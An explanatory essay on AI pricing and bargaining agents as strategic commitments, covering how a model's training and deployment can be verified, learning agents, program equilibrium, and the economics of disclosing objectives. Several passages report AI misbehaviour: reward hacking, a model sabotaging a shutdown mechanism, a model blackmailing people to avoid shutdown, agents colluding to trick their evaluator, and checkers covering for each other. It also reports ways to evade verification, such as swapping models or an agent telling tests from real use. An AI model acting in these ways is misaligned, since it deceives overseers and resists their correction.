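Releasing the agent's weights solves a different part of the problem. Once others have downloaded the file, A can't take it back or alter their copies, and B can test its own copy as thoroughly as it likes. But A can still run a different agent. It could publish an aggressive agent to scare B off, then use an ordinary one if B enters anyway. The release binds A only where other people run the agent. For example, if independent sellers had installed it on their own computers, A could offer them a new version but couldn't make them use it.

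A could also give an outsider control over changes, so that any update needed the outsider's approval or several months' notice. As in the investor example, an outsider who gains nothing by refusing will agree to a change as soon as A makes it worthwhile. A regulator enforcing a legal waiting period would be harder to buy off, but it would have to be willing to prolong a price war that was hurting both A and B.

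### Proving how a model was trained

To rely on A's agent as a commitment, B would need evidence showing how A trained it, that A is running it, and that A will keep running it. Researchers have made the most progress on verifying that A is running the agent.

A verifier who repeats parts of the training needs to know that the developer hasn't altered the records since. The developer can show this by publishing hashes, or digital fingerprints, of the data, the reward code and each saved copy of the model. The verifier then repeats randomly chosen intervals of the training. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) describe such a scheme in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*.

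Random checks save a lot of computing. If A had falsified 1% of the intervals, a verifier who repeated 100 randomly chosen intervals would have a 63% chance of finding at least one false one, and a verifier who repeated 300 would have a 95% chance. But A might need to falsify only a few intervals for a short stage of reinforcement learning. A could also train the model further after the record ends, so proof of training has little value without proof of what A is running.

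The rounding differences that make cheating harder to recognise are becoming easier to control. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, gave a Qwen model the same prompt 1,000 times with its randomness switched off, and got 80 different answers. The answers differed because the server grouped requests in batches of varying size, which changed the order of some additions and so how the results were rounded. When the researchers rewrote the calculations to avoid this, all 1,000 answers were identical, though the model ran more slowly.

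Repeating the training requires A to show the verifier its data and reward code. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this, because it certifies mathematically that a calculation was done correctly and reveals nothing else about it. In principle, A could prove to B that its agent's reward depended on market share without revealing the rest of its training recipe, which B could otherwise copy.

Proofs of training still take far too long to produce for large models. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image-recognition model with 10 million parameters. Llama 3.1 405B has about 40,000 times as many. If the time grew in proportion on the same hardware, proving one step would take more than a year. Checking the finished proof took only 130 milliseconds, so B's part is already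 practical.

### Proving which model is running

Some processors can report what software they have loaded. The chip computes a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a secret key the manufacturer built in. An outsider checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the expected one. Nvidia has offered a version of this, which it calls confidential computing, since its H100 generation of AI chips. *Attestable Audits* (2025), by Schnabl and colleagues, describes a prototype that runs safety tests on a model inside protected hardware. The auditor does not need to see the model's weights, and users can later check that they are using the model that passed.

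A could use the same method to show that its prices came from a particular agent with particular instructions. The weakness is that A owns the computers. In October 2025, a group including researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue published TEE.fail, an attack that uses less than $1,000 of equipment to read data passing between a server's processor and memory. They extracted the secret signing keys from Intel and AMD systems, and showed that a stolen key could also undermine the guarantees for Nvidia's chips. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which an ordinary hacker wouldn't have but A would. B should therefore put more trust in a report from hardware that a third party owns and guards.

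Outsiders can also check a model by its answers, if they have a trusted copy to compare it with. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin compared answers from 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with answers from the weights Meta released. The patterns of answers from 11 of the services were measurably different. The companies may have compressed the models to save money, so the differences don't prove cheating, but they show that customers can't assume from a model's name that they are getting the version its developer released.

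A company that is trying to hide a substitution is harder to catch. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), by Cai and colleagues, found that tests based only on the text of the answers work poorly when the substitute is a slightly compressed version of the same model, or when the company uses it for only some requests. The check becomes much more sensitive when the company cooperates more. In *DiFR* (2025), by Karvonen and colleagues, the company shares the random numbers it used to choose each word, so that a verifier can see whether the trusted copy would have chosen the same ones. This method detected heavy compression almost perfectly within 300 tokens.

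These tests suit a model that A sells to the public. For a pricing agent that A uses internally, B would have to rely on protected hardware or an inspector. The check would also have to cover everything else that affects the price, including the agent's instructions and the data it receives. It would have to cover any manager who can overrule the agent too, because even a genuine agent won't deter anyone if A can ignore its decisions.

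Even a complete check shows A's objective only at the time of the check. The hardware can reveal that A has replaced its agent, but it doesn't stop A from doing so. If B learns about the change after deciding to stay out, it can still reconsider. If B has already entered, it benefits when A switches to an ordinary agent. Continuous monitoring therefore helps B much more than it helps A make a credible threat.

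Much of the research on combining these methods is about catching training that agreements between governments forbid. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker and colleagues, recommends overlapping checks, including security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. It cautions that many of the necessary technologies do not exist yet or have not been tested by serious attempts to break them.

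## Do these results apply to trained AI agents?

Even a perfect record of how developer A trained its agent would show developer B only what the training rewarded, and the agent may do something else. A published reward is therefore weaker evidence of conduct than a published pay scheme. However, agents that meet repeatedly can learn from each other's actions, so a distorted objective can sometimes influence a rival that has never seen it.

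### A reward is not a pay scheme

If an owner doubles a manager's sales bonus, the manager can change the firm's output immediately. But a reward function usually plays no part after training, so A's agent sets prices based on whatever tendencies it acquired in training.

Those tendencies can depart from the objective in more than one way. In reward hacking, a model scores well without doing what the developer wanted, like the boat-racing system that circled for points. In goal misgeneralisation, a model learns a goal that fitted the reward in training but leads to different behaviour in new circumstances. Suppose A rewards its pricing agent for market share and trains it in simulations where every new competitor runs out of money within a month. The agent might learn to fight for market share indefinitely, or only to cut prices for a month. Both would earn the same reward in training, and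 B would find out which the agent had learned only if it stayed in the market for more than a month.

This matters for deterrence. In the entry example, B stays out if it thinks the probability of a price war is above two thirds. If B is 95% sure that a human manager has an aggressive contract, and such managers always fight, it stays out. But if B is 95% sure that an AI agent was trained on an aggressive reward, it may still think that such training produces an agent that fights only 65% of the time. If B also assumes that an agent trained on any other reward would never fight, it puts the probability of a price war at about 62% and enters.

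In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) warn that developers can't be sure what their agents are optimising. They cite an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which a language model fine-tuned to write insecure code also suggested that a user having trouble with a spouse hire an assassin. A competitor who had read the training examples could have predicted the insecure code but probably not the advice. In other tests from 2025, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down, and Anthropic's Claude tended to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down. These behaviours probably wouldn't have appeared in either company's list of rewards.

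*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) cites reports on a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Several agents worked together to trick their evaluator, and some ended their own runs to obtain information for others. This seemed to be against their individual interests, so an observer who assumed that each agent was maximising its own score would have predicted their behaviour incorrectly.

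An agent can also fail to achieve a goal because it isn't capable enough. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood distinguish this from having the wrong goal. In their example, a self-driving car may take the wrong route because its preferences differ from its passenger's or because it can't calculate the best route. B can't learn anything about the second problem from A's published objective. A's agent may have learned to seek market share but still misjudge which price would win it.

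A trained agent can still be a useful commitment. A manager may stop fighting when they realise the firm is about to fail, whereas a model with a strong tendency to cut prices may carry on. But B can learn about that tendency only by testing or watching the agent, because it isn't in the reward function.

### Giving your own agent a false goal

Seeing an agent's actions may be enough, even if its objective is hidden, at least when the agents meet many times. In Kolumbus and Nisan (2022), *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, people give their preferences to software agents, which then play the same game repeatedly on their behalf. Each agent sees what the others did in earlier rounds, but not what their users told them. The agents minimise regret, which is how much more an agent could have earned by always playing the best single action. Over a long enough game, an agent's average regret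 falls to zero.

In Kolumbus and Nisan's simplest example, users can do better by lying to their own agents. The payoffs below reproduce the example's results.

| | B's agent picks left | B's agent picks right |
|---|---|---|
| **A's agent picks top** | A 1, B 3 | A 3, B 4 |
| **A's agent picks bottom** | A 2, B 2 | A 4, B 1 |

If both users are honest, A's agent learns to pick bottom, which is better for A whatever B's agent does. B's agent then learns to pick left, and A gets 2.

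Now suppose A tells its agent that top and left together are worth 5, when they are really worth 1. The agent now wants to pick top whenever B's agent picks left. But when A's agent picks top, B's agent does better by switching to right, which makes A's agent want to return to bottom. The agents keep adjusting to each other. Over time, A's agent picks top half the time and B's agent picks left a quarter of the time. A's average payoff, using the true values, is

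½ × (¼ × 1 + ¾ × 3) + ½ × (¼ × 2 + ¾ × 4) = 3

A has gained 1 by misleading its own agent. B's agent learned that right had become more profitable without ever learning what A wanted or what A had told its agent.

As A exaggerates more, its payoff approaches 3.5. B can respond by misreporting too. If B tells its agent that top and left are worth just under 4 to it instead of 3, the agents end up picking top and right nearly all the time. A then gets about 3 and B about 4, so both do better than if they had been honest.

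Kolumbus and Nisan prove that, if the user can misreport enough of their preferences, this incentive exists whenever one player has an action that is best in all circumstances but would get more by committing to a different action first.

### The quantity market without visible contracts

Kolumbus and Nisan also study firms that choose quantities. Their numerical example is the earlier quantity market in different units. Telling an agent that each unit costs 15 less than its true cost has the same effect as giving a manager a bonus of 15 per unit, because both then maximise the same objective.

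The rival's agent can respond without seeing the bonus. Suppose the two agents take turns choosing their best output, given what the other last produced. Both start at 20 units, and then owner 1 secretly adds the bonus.

| Period | Agent 1's output | Agent 2's output | Price | Firm 1's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bonus | 20 | 20 | 20 | 400 |
| 1 | 27.5 | 20 | 12.5 | 344 |
| 2 | 27.5 | 16.3 | 16.3 | 447 |
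| 3 | 29.4 | 16.3 | 14.4 | 422 |
| 4 | 29.4 | 15.3 | 15.3 | 450 |
| Long run | 30 | 15 | 15 | 450 |

The bonus costs firm 1 money in the first period, as secret bonuses did in Katz's analysis. But agent 2 sees the extra output and cuts its own, and by the third period firm 1 has earned more in total than it would have without the bonus. The regret-minimising agents in Kolumbus and Nisan's model learn more gradually, but their average outputs approach the same long-run levels.

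Owner 1 also has less reason to drop the bonus secretly. If it did so after agent 2 had settled at 15 units, agent 1 would cut its output to 22.5 and firm 1 would earn 506 in the next period. Agent 2 would then start to raise its output, and firm 1's profit would fall towards 400.

Owner 2 can mislead its own agent in the same way. Each owner then adds the equivalent of a bonus of 12, and both firms earn 288, as they did with visible contracts. So in this market, repeated play by learning agents can have the same effect as disclosure, including the harm to the owners.

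The effect of misreporting varies between games. In a variant of matching pennies, a game in which one player wants the choices to match and the other doesn't, Kolumbus and Nisan find that one player could raise its payoff from 1/5 to 1/3 if it were the only one to misreport. If both players misreport as well as they can, their payoffs are the same as if both had been honest. In related work on repeated auctions, they found that users do best to be honest when winners pay their own bid, but not when winners pay the second-highest bid.

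The agents in these models are also rather simple, and never try to punish a rival or guess why it has changed its behaviour. A language model acting for firm 2 might retaliate, as the students in Berlin did, or recognise what owner 1 was doing and warn its own user.

### When learning agents miss the threat

Learning works less well for threats. *Game Manipulators* (Ramírez, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2023) describes binding offers, made by a player or an outsider, of the form "pay me a fee, or I will change the game". In one case, the first player demands a fee of 3 from the second and promises that, if the second refuses, the first will pay them 2 whenever they choose a certain action. The second player should pay the fee, because that leaves them with 7, while the promised payments would tempt them into an outcome worth 6 to them.

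Ramírez and colleagues simulated learning agents in several games of this kind. The agents avoided actions that were always worse than some alternative, but they did not always reach the subgame-perfect equilibrium. In some cases, outsiders would have been better off not making the offer.

A learning agent acting for B might similarly have to enter A's market several times before it learned that entry leads to a price war. A's aggressive agent would have to fight each time, although in theory a successful threat costs nothing. With the payoffs from the entry example, each price war costs A 2 compared with keeping its price, and each later period without a competitor gains it 3. If B's agent entered for 30 periods before it learned, A would need more than 20 periods without a competitor afterwards to make a net gain. A language model could perhaps learn faster by reading about A's reputation,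 but B would again have to judge whether the account was true.

### Learning a pricing algorithm from prices

Pricing algorithms react quickly and leave a public record, so rivals have plenty of data to learn from. In *Pricing with algorithms*, Lamba and Zhuk (2022) define a pricing algorithm as a rule that sets a seller's price in response to the competitor's latest price. In their model, sellers can revise their algorithms only at random intervals, but the algorithms react almost immediately between revisions. A seller who is about to revise can learn the rival's whole rule by trying each possible price and observing the response. This takes at most one price change per possible price, and costs the seller almost nothing if the changes are quick.

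Suppose the firms in the earlier price market can charge only 4 (the competitive price) or 6 (the price that maximises their joint profit). The table gives firm 1's profit first.

| | Firm 2 charges 4 | Firm 2 charges 6 |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 charges 4** | 32, 32 | 40, 24 |
| **Firm 1 charges 6** | 24, 40 | 36, 36 |

If the firms set their prices once, both charge 4. With algorithms, that outcome is unstable. If firm 1's algorithm always charges 4, firm 2 can choose one that matches firm 1's price. Firm 2 still earns 32 at first, but when firm 1 next revises its algorithm, it will discover that firm 2 matches every price. Firm 1 can then adopt a matching algorithm that starts at 6, and both firms will charge 6 and earn 36. Undercutting is no longer profitable, because the other algorithm responds before many customers arrive.

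Lamba and Zhuk prove that with two possible prices and standard profit functions, including those with linear demand, the higher price is the only equilibrium outcome. With more prices, both sellers still earn more than the competitive profit, and at least one eventually earns close to the monopoly profit or more. Some of these results depend on the type of equilibrium Lamba and Zhuk chose, in which sellers consider only the current algorithms and not the history of play. Relaxing this restriction allows a much wider range of outcomes, including conflict.

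Sellers in this model don't need to know why a rival's algorithm behaves as it does. If A trained its agent to win market share, and the agent undercuts every price, B will learn that it does this from a few experiments. An agent trained on a different reward that followed the same rule would have the same effect on B. The important commitment is to the rule itself, which A can't revise immediately.

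Some evidence comes from real markets. Lamba and Zhuk cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, which found that algorithmic pricing increased profit margins only at stations with local competition. In markets with two stations, margins rose only if both adopted algorithmic pricing. This fits the idea that the algorithms respond to each other, though it doesn't show what objectives the stations gave them.

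Other algorithms may not reach high prices. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) compares several algorithms that learn by trying out prices and repeating those that do well. UCB-T kept prices above the competitive level when it played against copies of itself, while the others priced at the competitive level. UCB-T's prices fell towards that level as the number of sellers grew. When ten sellers were split between UCB-T and a different algorithm, prices were above the competitive level only if most of the sellers used UCB-T.

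### Agents that can read each other

Software agents could in principle inspect each other's code before acting. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the idea of a program equilibrium. Each player submits a program that can read the other player's program, and the programs form an equilibrium if neither player would gain by submitting a different one.

Duclaux and colleagues illustrate this with the prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. Without programs, both players defect.

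Tennenholtz's solution is a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, each gets 2. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 0, so neither gains by switching. But a single harmless difference in the code would end the cooperation.

A later program, DupocBot, avoids this by cooperating only if it can find a mathematical proof, up to a certain length, that the other program will cooperate with it. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that two copies of DupocBot will both find this proof and cooperate if they can search for long enough proofs, even though each copy's cooperation seems to depend on the other cooperating first.

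Unlike a manager with a visible contract, these programs can make their behaviour depend on the other program. They also differ from a trained model because their code fully determines what they do. B could read A's entire reward function and still be unable to prove anything about A's agent. Even the agent's weights would be hard to use this way, since nobody can yet derive a large model's behaviour from them the way DupocBot reasons about a short program.

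### How much transparency is enough to cooperate

Duclaux and colleagues therefore consider agents that can only partly see each other. Their main tool is a transparency map, a function that takes the program an opponent submits and returns a belief about what that program is. The belief is a list of probabilities, one for each possible program, and a player's own program receives this list instead of the opponent's code. With full transparency, the list gives the opponent's actual program a probability of 1, and with no transparency, the list is the same whatever the opponent submits.

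Each program also has a caution level. It cooperates only if the chance that its opponent is a program it would cooperate with is at least that high. Suppose the map gives a 70% chance that the opponent is DupocBot and a 30% chance that it is a program that always defects. A DupocBot with a caution level of 0.6 would cooperate, while one with a level of 0.8 would defect.

Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always substitute a program that acts differently but looks the same to the opponent, the possible equilibrium outcomes are the same as if the programs could see nothing, leaving aside randomised choices. This is a serious problem for published rewards if A can change what its agent does in a price war without changing the published reward, for example by altering the training examples. The publication then gives B's agent nothing useful to respond to. Tests have a similar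 weakness if A's agent can tell a test from a real negotiation.

For their experiments, Duclaux and colleagues used eight programs, including DupocBot, one that always cooperates and one that always defects. With full transparency, they found three groups of equilibria:

| Chance that both cooperate | Average payoff to each player |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2 |
| 11/18, or about 61% | 1.5 |
| 0% | 0 |

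To see which of these was most likely to emerge, they simulated populations in which programs with higher payoffs became more common. Every population ended in full cooperation with the smaller set of programs, and 97.5% did with a larger set of ten.

They then varied the transparency, which is the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the map removes, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Some maps made programs with similar behavior look alike, and others did this for programs with similar code. At a caution level of 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 led to mutual defection, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it.

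Less cautious programs needed less information. At a caution level of 0.5, full cooperation began at a transparency of 0.14 when the maps were based on behaviour, and 0.07 when they were based on code. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency. There were a few exceptions to this pattern at low transparency, where some populations kept cycling. A few of the outcomes depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs. When the researchers assumed the opposite answer, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no longer a single threshold.

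Cooperation here means only that the agents benefit each other. In the price market, both agents would cooperate by charging 6, and customers would pay 50% more. Duclaux and colleagues worry mainly about AI systems that check each other's work, which might cooperate by not reporting each other's mistakes. A regulator who made competing agents fully visible to each other might help them do this. However, the experiments used short programs and a very simple game, and the researchers acknowledge a large gap between these and language models.

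### Agents in markets and companies in a race

These results apply most directly to agents that bargain, bid or set prices. Such agents often act many times a day, and their objectives affect the actions that rivals respond to. Hadfield and Koh suggest studying a "preference selection game," in which people choose their AI agents' reward functions and the agents then bargain with each other. A person would often want a reward function that puts less weight on reaching a deal than they do themselves.

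Suppose developers A and B each train an agent, and the two agents negotiate how to divide $10. If A trains its agent to refuse anything below $7 and B's agent learns this, B's agent should accept $3. But if B trains its agent the same way, the agents never agree and both sides get nothing. Employers can make human negotiators only so stubborn. Hadfield and Koh point out that developers can in principle choose an AI agent's preferences much more freely, and warn that this could lead to a "race to the bottom".

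Competition between AI companies for customers and more capable models is different, because managers at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic decide when to release a model, what to charge for it and how much to spend on research. A chatbot's training objective affects how good the product is, and competitors respond mostly to the product. If OpenAI rewarded its models for keeping users online, Anthropic might lose customers whether or not it knew about the reward.

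The closest equivalent of a manager's contract in this race is probably the managers' own contracts, or a company rule that they can't easily change. A model's objective would matter more if the company let the model make the managers' decisions. For example, it might let an AI system divide its computing power among research projects, and make it hard for managers to overrule the system. Rivals would then have a good reason to care whether the system's objective was profit or staying ahead of everyone else.

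### Has any developer done this?

None of the disclosures, leaks or court cases described earlier shows a developer distorting a training objective to change a rival's behavior. OpenAI's stated reason for giving its models goals that differ from its own does not involve competitors. Hadfield and Koh present their preference selection game as a possibility and give no example of a company that has tried it.

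It would also be easy to mistake a user's correction of their own agent's behaviour for a strategic distortion. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* gives the example of a bidding agent with a safety rule that limits its bids to 40% of the value its user reports. If an item is worth $100 and the best bid is $50, the agent bids only $40 for an honest user, but bids $50 for one who reports a value of $125. In tests with language models from five providers, all given a similar cap, honest users earned less than they could have with every model, and could recover the difference by exaggerating. They would gain from exaggerating even if no rival ever responded.

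A developer that wanted to deter rivals with a visible objective would have to tell them about it, and a public announcement should be fairly easy to find. A distortion that works through repeated play needs no announcement. From outside, the company would appear to accept low profits for a while and do better once its competitors cut back, just as it would with a successful launch discount. An investigator would probably need internal documents showing that the company chose the objective because of how it expected competitors to react.

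## Does disclosure take away the value of distorting an objective?

Disclosure can take away the value of a distorted objective or create it, depending on how the distortion works. If a developer secretly trains its assistant to steer users, it loses its advantage when the users find out. But training a pricing agent to fight for market share usually gives a developer an advantage only if rivals know about it. A law that makes training objectives public could therefore discourage the first practice and encourage the second.

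### Distortions that need secrecy

Suppose a developer sells a shopping assistant. Honest advice is worth $10 a month to each user, so the developer charges $10. It could instead train the assistant to favour sellers that pay a commission. The commissions would bring in $5 a month per user, but users would buy worse products and value the advice at only $4 a month. The table shows the developer's monthly income per user.

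| | Users believe the advice is honest | Users know the training objective |
|---|---|---|
| **The assistant is honest** | $10 | $10 |
| **The assistant favours paying sellers** | $15 | $9 |

Steering pays while users trust the assistant. Once they can see the objective, the developer earns more by being honest.

Secrecy can also hurt an honest developer. Users who can't check the objective but know the developer is tempted to steer will pay only $4. The developer then earns $9 by steering and $4 by being honest, so it steers, although it would rather prove its honesty and charge $10.

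Disclosure doesn't always end the distortion, though. If the commission were $7, the developer could steer users openly, charge $4 and earn $11. Many free services funded by advertising work roughly like this. Disclosure also achieves little if users don't read it or have no alternative, or if the harm is to others, such as sellers whose better products the assistant ignores.

The closest field evidence concerns investors. Managers sometimes exaggerate their company's earnings, and how much they gain by it depends on how the company pays them. A 2006 US rule forced public companies to explain how they pay their top executives. Zheng and Zou found that investors then responded more strongly to earnings reports from companies subject to the rule than to reports from companies not yet subject to it. The investors could apparently interpret a report better once they knew what managers had to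 gain by exaggerating. Ordinary consumers are unlikely to read a product's reward function that carefully.

### Distortions that need an audience

In the quantity market, a sales bonus works by making the rival produce less. Suppose that before signing any contracts, each owner commits to either disclosing or hiding its manager's contract. An owner who hides the contract offers no bonus, because a secret bonus would cost money without reducing the rival's output. The table gives firm 1's profit first.

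| | Firm 2 hides | Firm 2 discloses |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 hides** | 400, 400 | 225, 450 |
| **Firm 1 discloses** | 450, 225 | 288, 288 |

Firm 1 earns 50 more by disclosing its contract if firm 2 hides its own, and 63 more if firm 2 discloses. The same is true for firm 2, so both disclose, and each earns 112 less than if both had hidden their contracts. Baik and Lee published a general result of this kind in 2019. *Disclosure of Managerial Contract Information in a Vertically Related Market* (Kopel and Putz, 2020) summarises it as showing that both owners always choose to disclose, whether the firms compete on quantity or price.

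Buyers benefit from this. Their benefit in the next table is the most they would have paid for the goods minus what they actually pay.

| Who discloses | Price | Firms' combined profit | Buyers' benefit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | 20 | 800 | 800 | 1,600 |
| One firm | 15 | 675 | 1,012.5 | 1,687.5 |
| Both firms | 12 | 576 | 1,152 | 1,728 |

Hughes and Williams (2008), in *Commitments and disclosure in oligopolies*, also find that disclosure increases the total. They call the outcome "Stackelberg warfare" because every firm tries to become the leader, which is the firm that moves first in the economist Stackelberg's analysis of markets.

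Even if both firms want to disclose anyway, a law that requires disclosure and penalizes lying could make their disclosures credible. The table assumes that rivals believe what they read, but a company that volunteers its manager's contract may have trouble convincing them.

Disclosure can even remove an advantage when a rival is reacting to a guess about a hidden objective. Suppose developer B stays out of developer A's market because it wrongly believes that A's agent is aggressive, and A earns 5. If A has to reveal that the agent is ordinary, B enters and A earns 2.

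Rivals can also exploit a distortion they can see. Suppose an item at auction is worth $100 to A and $60 to B, and A has trained its bidding agent with an extra reward for winning, so that it bids up to $120. If B doesn't know this, it drops out at $60 and A pays about that much. If B knows the limit and would benefit from weakening A, it can keep bidding until just below $120, and A pays nearly $20 more than the item is worth to A. The distortion helps A only if it persuades B not to bid at all.

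### When buyers lose

In the price market, visible contracts lead both managers to compete less aggressively. Disclosure is again the better choice for each owner, but only slightly. An owner who discloses earns 32.1 instead of 32 if the rival hides its contract, and 33.3 instead of 33.2 if the rival discloses. When both disclose, the price rises from 4 to 4.36. The firms together gain about 2.6 and buyers lose about 5.7, so a law that forced firms to disclose would leave buyers worse off.

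Softer competition can benefit the public. *Mandatory disclosure of managerial contracts in NGOs* (Kopel and Marini, 2022) models charities that compete for donations. When one charity spends more time on fundraising, the other does too, which leaves both with less time for their projects. If each can see how the other rewards its director, both can reward project work and discourage fundraising, and in the basic model both get more done. But with less competition for donors, the charities may crowd into the same popular projects. AI developers that rush releases because their rivals do might similarly benefit from visible goals that reward patience.

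Buyers can also lose when firms compete on quantity, if the firms share a supplier. Kopel and Putz find that firms that disclose may penalise their managers for sales, because the supplier charges less when it expects lower demand. If the products are similar, one firm may disclose and the other not. Requiring both to disclose increases total welfare but leaves buyers worse off. This could matter for AI, where many developers depend on the same few makers of advanced chips.

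The rule that owners always disclose has another exception. *Information sharing in a Cournot–Bertrand duopoly* (Kopel and Putz, 2021) models a market in which one firm chooses its quantity and the other its price. If their products are close substitutes, one of the firms keeps its contract private.

### Disclosing to a regulator, or only in part

Rivals learn nothing from a confidential report to a regulator. If both owners in the quantity market reported their contracts this way, neither would offer a bonus and the price would stay at 20. But the regulator could still catch the developer of the shopping assistant by comparing the assistant's reward with the developer's promises, so confidential disclosure can deter deception.

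Disclosure to a regulator can influence rivals indirectly by making a developer's public statements more believable. In the quantity market, owner 1 would gain about 56 by announcing a bonus of 15 and secretly dropping it. If the regulator had a one-in-four chance of catching the lie, any fine above 225 would make lying unprofitable, and firm 2 could believe the announcement. The fine would have to apply to the statement that firm 2 relies on. The EU's fines for misleading answers cover what a developer tells the Commission, so B would also need to know that A had given the Commission the same answer that A published.

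A developer that publishes its aim but not the reward can still weaken the reward. Suppose owner 1 proves that its manager receives some bonus for sales but doesn't reveal the amount. Firm 2 can't react to an amount it can't see, so owner 1 does best to pay the smallest bonus consistent with the announcement. If the announcement guarantees at least 5 per unit, firm 2 expects exactly 5 and firm 1 earns about 428, a little over half of the possible gain. If it guarantees no minimum, firm 1 earns barely more than 400.

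OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution have the same drawback for a rival that needs to know how strongly a model will pursue something. A rival that only has to decide whether to enter a market needs less detail. The statement "Our agent cuts prices whenever a competitor enters" would be enough if the rival had good reason to believe it.

A developer's statement that nobody can verify should normally have no effect on a rival, unless the developer has no reason to lie. If developers A and B would both lose money by building assistants for the same industry, and A says it is training one for hospitals, B can probably believe A and build one for banks instead.

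In practice, companies sometimes believe their rivals' false statements. *Oligopoly, Disclosure, and Earnings Management* (Bagnoli and Watts, 2010) analyses firms that bias their published accounts to gain an advantage over competitors. Its motivating case is WorldCom, an American telephone company that committed accounting fraud. Michael Armstrong, who ran its competitor AT&T from 1997 to 2002, blamed the fraud for AT&T's inability to compete and its decision to break itself up. Armstrong had an obvious interest in blaming someone else, but his account shows how a competitor could waste money trying to match false results.

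### What happened when companies had to explain executive pay

The 2006 US rule also provides the best available test of whether disclosure makes companies distort their managers' goals. Companies already had to publish how much they paid their top executives. The new rule required them to explain which measures determined that pay and what executives would receive for reaching each target, so rivals could see what a chief executive was paid to pursue.

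Bloomfield (2018), in *Compensation Disclosures and the Weaponization of Executive Pay*, recorded whether chief executives at 866 companies had any pay tied to a sales target between 2002 and 2009. Theory predicts that such targets will become more common after the disclosure rule, but only where firms' actions are strategic substitutes, as in the quantity market, and mainly at companies large enough to affect their rivals.

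Companies whose financial year ended in December had to comply with the rule for 2006, and most others for 2007, so Bloomfield compared the two groups in 2006, using only companies with above-median market shares. Because it is hard to tell which kind of competition an industry has, Bloomfield classified industries in three ways: by how a company's extra sales affect its profit when rivals sell more, by investment in buildings and equipment, and by spending on research and advertising. The table shows the extra increase in sales targets, in percentage points, among the companies that had to comply first.

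| | Rivals' sales | Buildings and equipment | Research and advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic substitutes | 13.2 | 11.0 | 10.2 |
| Strategic complements | 2.3 | 4.0 | −0.3 |

The increases in the first row are statistically significant, but those in the second are not. A year later, when the remaining companies in the first group of industries had to comply, their use of sales targets rose by about 12 points as well.

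Sales targets may instead have become a better way to motivate managers. Bloomfield, Gipper and colleagues (2020) point out that most bonus plans already leave out some costs, and that boards choose their measures partly because companies may record a cost and the resulting benefit at different times. But this change would have had to affect large companies in particular industries in the same year as the rule. Bloomfield also found no similar change in targets for earnings or cash flow, or in the share of pay that depended on performance.

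The evidence that rivals cut back in response is weaker. Companies that adopted sales targets spent about 5% more on production. Bloomfield reports that, in industries with strategic substitutes, a typical increase in rivals' disclosed use of sales targets was associated with a 2.6% fall in a company's own production costs. That figure seems to measure the difference between the two kinds of industry. Adding the relevant estimates gives a fall of about 0.9% within the substitute industries, or 1.5% with controls for industry and year. Bloomfield found no clear relation when undisclosed targets were included, but that estimate is too imprecise to show that disclosure made the difference.

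The study has other limits. Companies don't choose their financial year-end at random, so the two groups may have differed in ways that mattered in 2006. The data show whether a company used a sales target but not how much weight the target carried. The three classifications also often give different results. The computer industry, for example, counts as having strategic substitutes under the second but not under the other two.

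The published version, *Compensation disclosures and strategic commitment* (Bloomfield, 2021), reports that the new pay plans coincided with higher production spending and lower profit margins. The model of quantity competition predicts this when both firms disclose, though other things could also have reduced margins in those years. Kopel and Marini mention a 2013 study of airlines by Vrettos whose results are consistent with this. Executives earned less when rivals did well if the airlines' actions were strategic substitutes, which gave those executives a reason to compete harder. If the actions were complements, executives earned more when rivals did well.

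Even after 2006, published pay plans weren't fully binding. Bloomfield cites earlier research showing that companies had often departed from plans they disclosed voluntarily, and a pay consultant who thought such departures became rarer once companies had to explain them. But Kim and Shin's *Enhanced Compensation Disclosure and Ex Post Discretionary Adjustments of Realized Performance* reports that companies increasingly adjusted the earnings figure itself when deciding bonuses. An AI developer could similarly leave its published reward unchanged but give new instructions to the model that grades the answers.

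### The cost of copying

Disclosure can also help rivals copy a developer's methods. Bagnoli and Watts (2011), in *Delegating Disclosure and Control*, describe a result by Hughes and Williams that firms will still disclose their managers' contracts voluntarily if the cost is small enough. In the quantity market, the limits follow from the table of profits:

- If copying costs each firm that discloses less than 50, both disclose.
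- If it costs more than 63, neither discloses, and each earns 400.
- If it costs between 50 and 63, each firm discloses only if it expects the other to, so both may disclose or neither.

A high risk of copying protects the firms from a contest that would hurt them both, while buyers keep paying 20. A disclosure law would lower the price to 12, but it could still do more harm than good. If copying cost each firm 70 and benefited nobody, the total in the earlier table would fall from 1,600 to 1,588. In reality, the company that copies and its customers usually benefit, but developers may also invest less in methods they will have to give away. An inspector who confirmed only the goal would avoid much of this harm.

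Reward functions may also reveal business information. If A gives its agent a large reward for winning hospital customers, B might conclude that A expects strong demand from hospitals. Darrough (1993) shows that firms competing on quantity wouldn't commit to sharing what they know about demand, although both they and their customers might be better off if a regulator required it. In that case a disclosure law could help the firms, unlike in the quantity market, where it costs them 112 each.

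### Keeping people from gaming the reward

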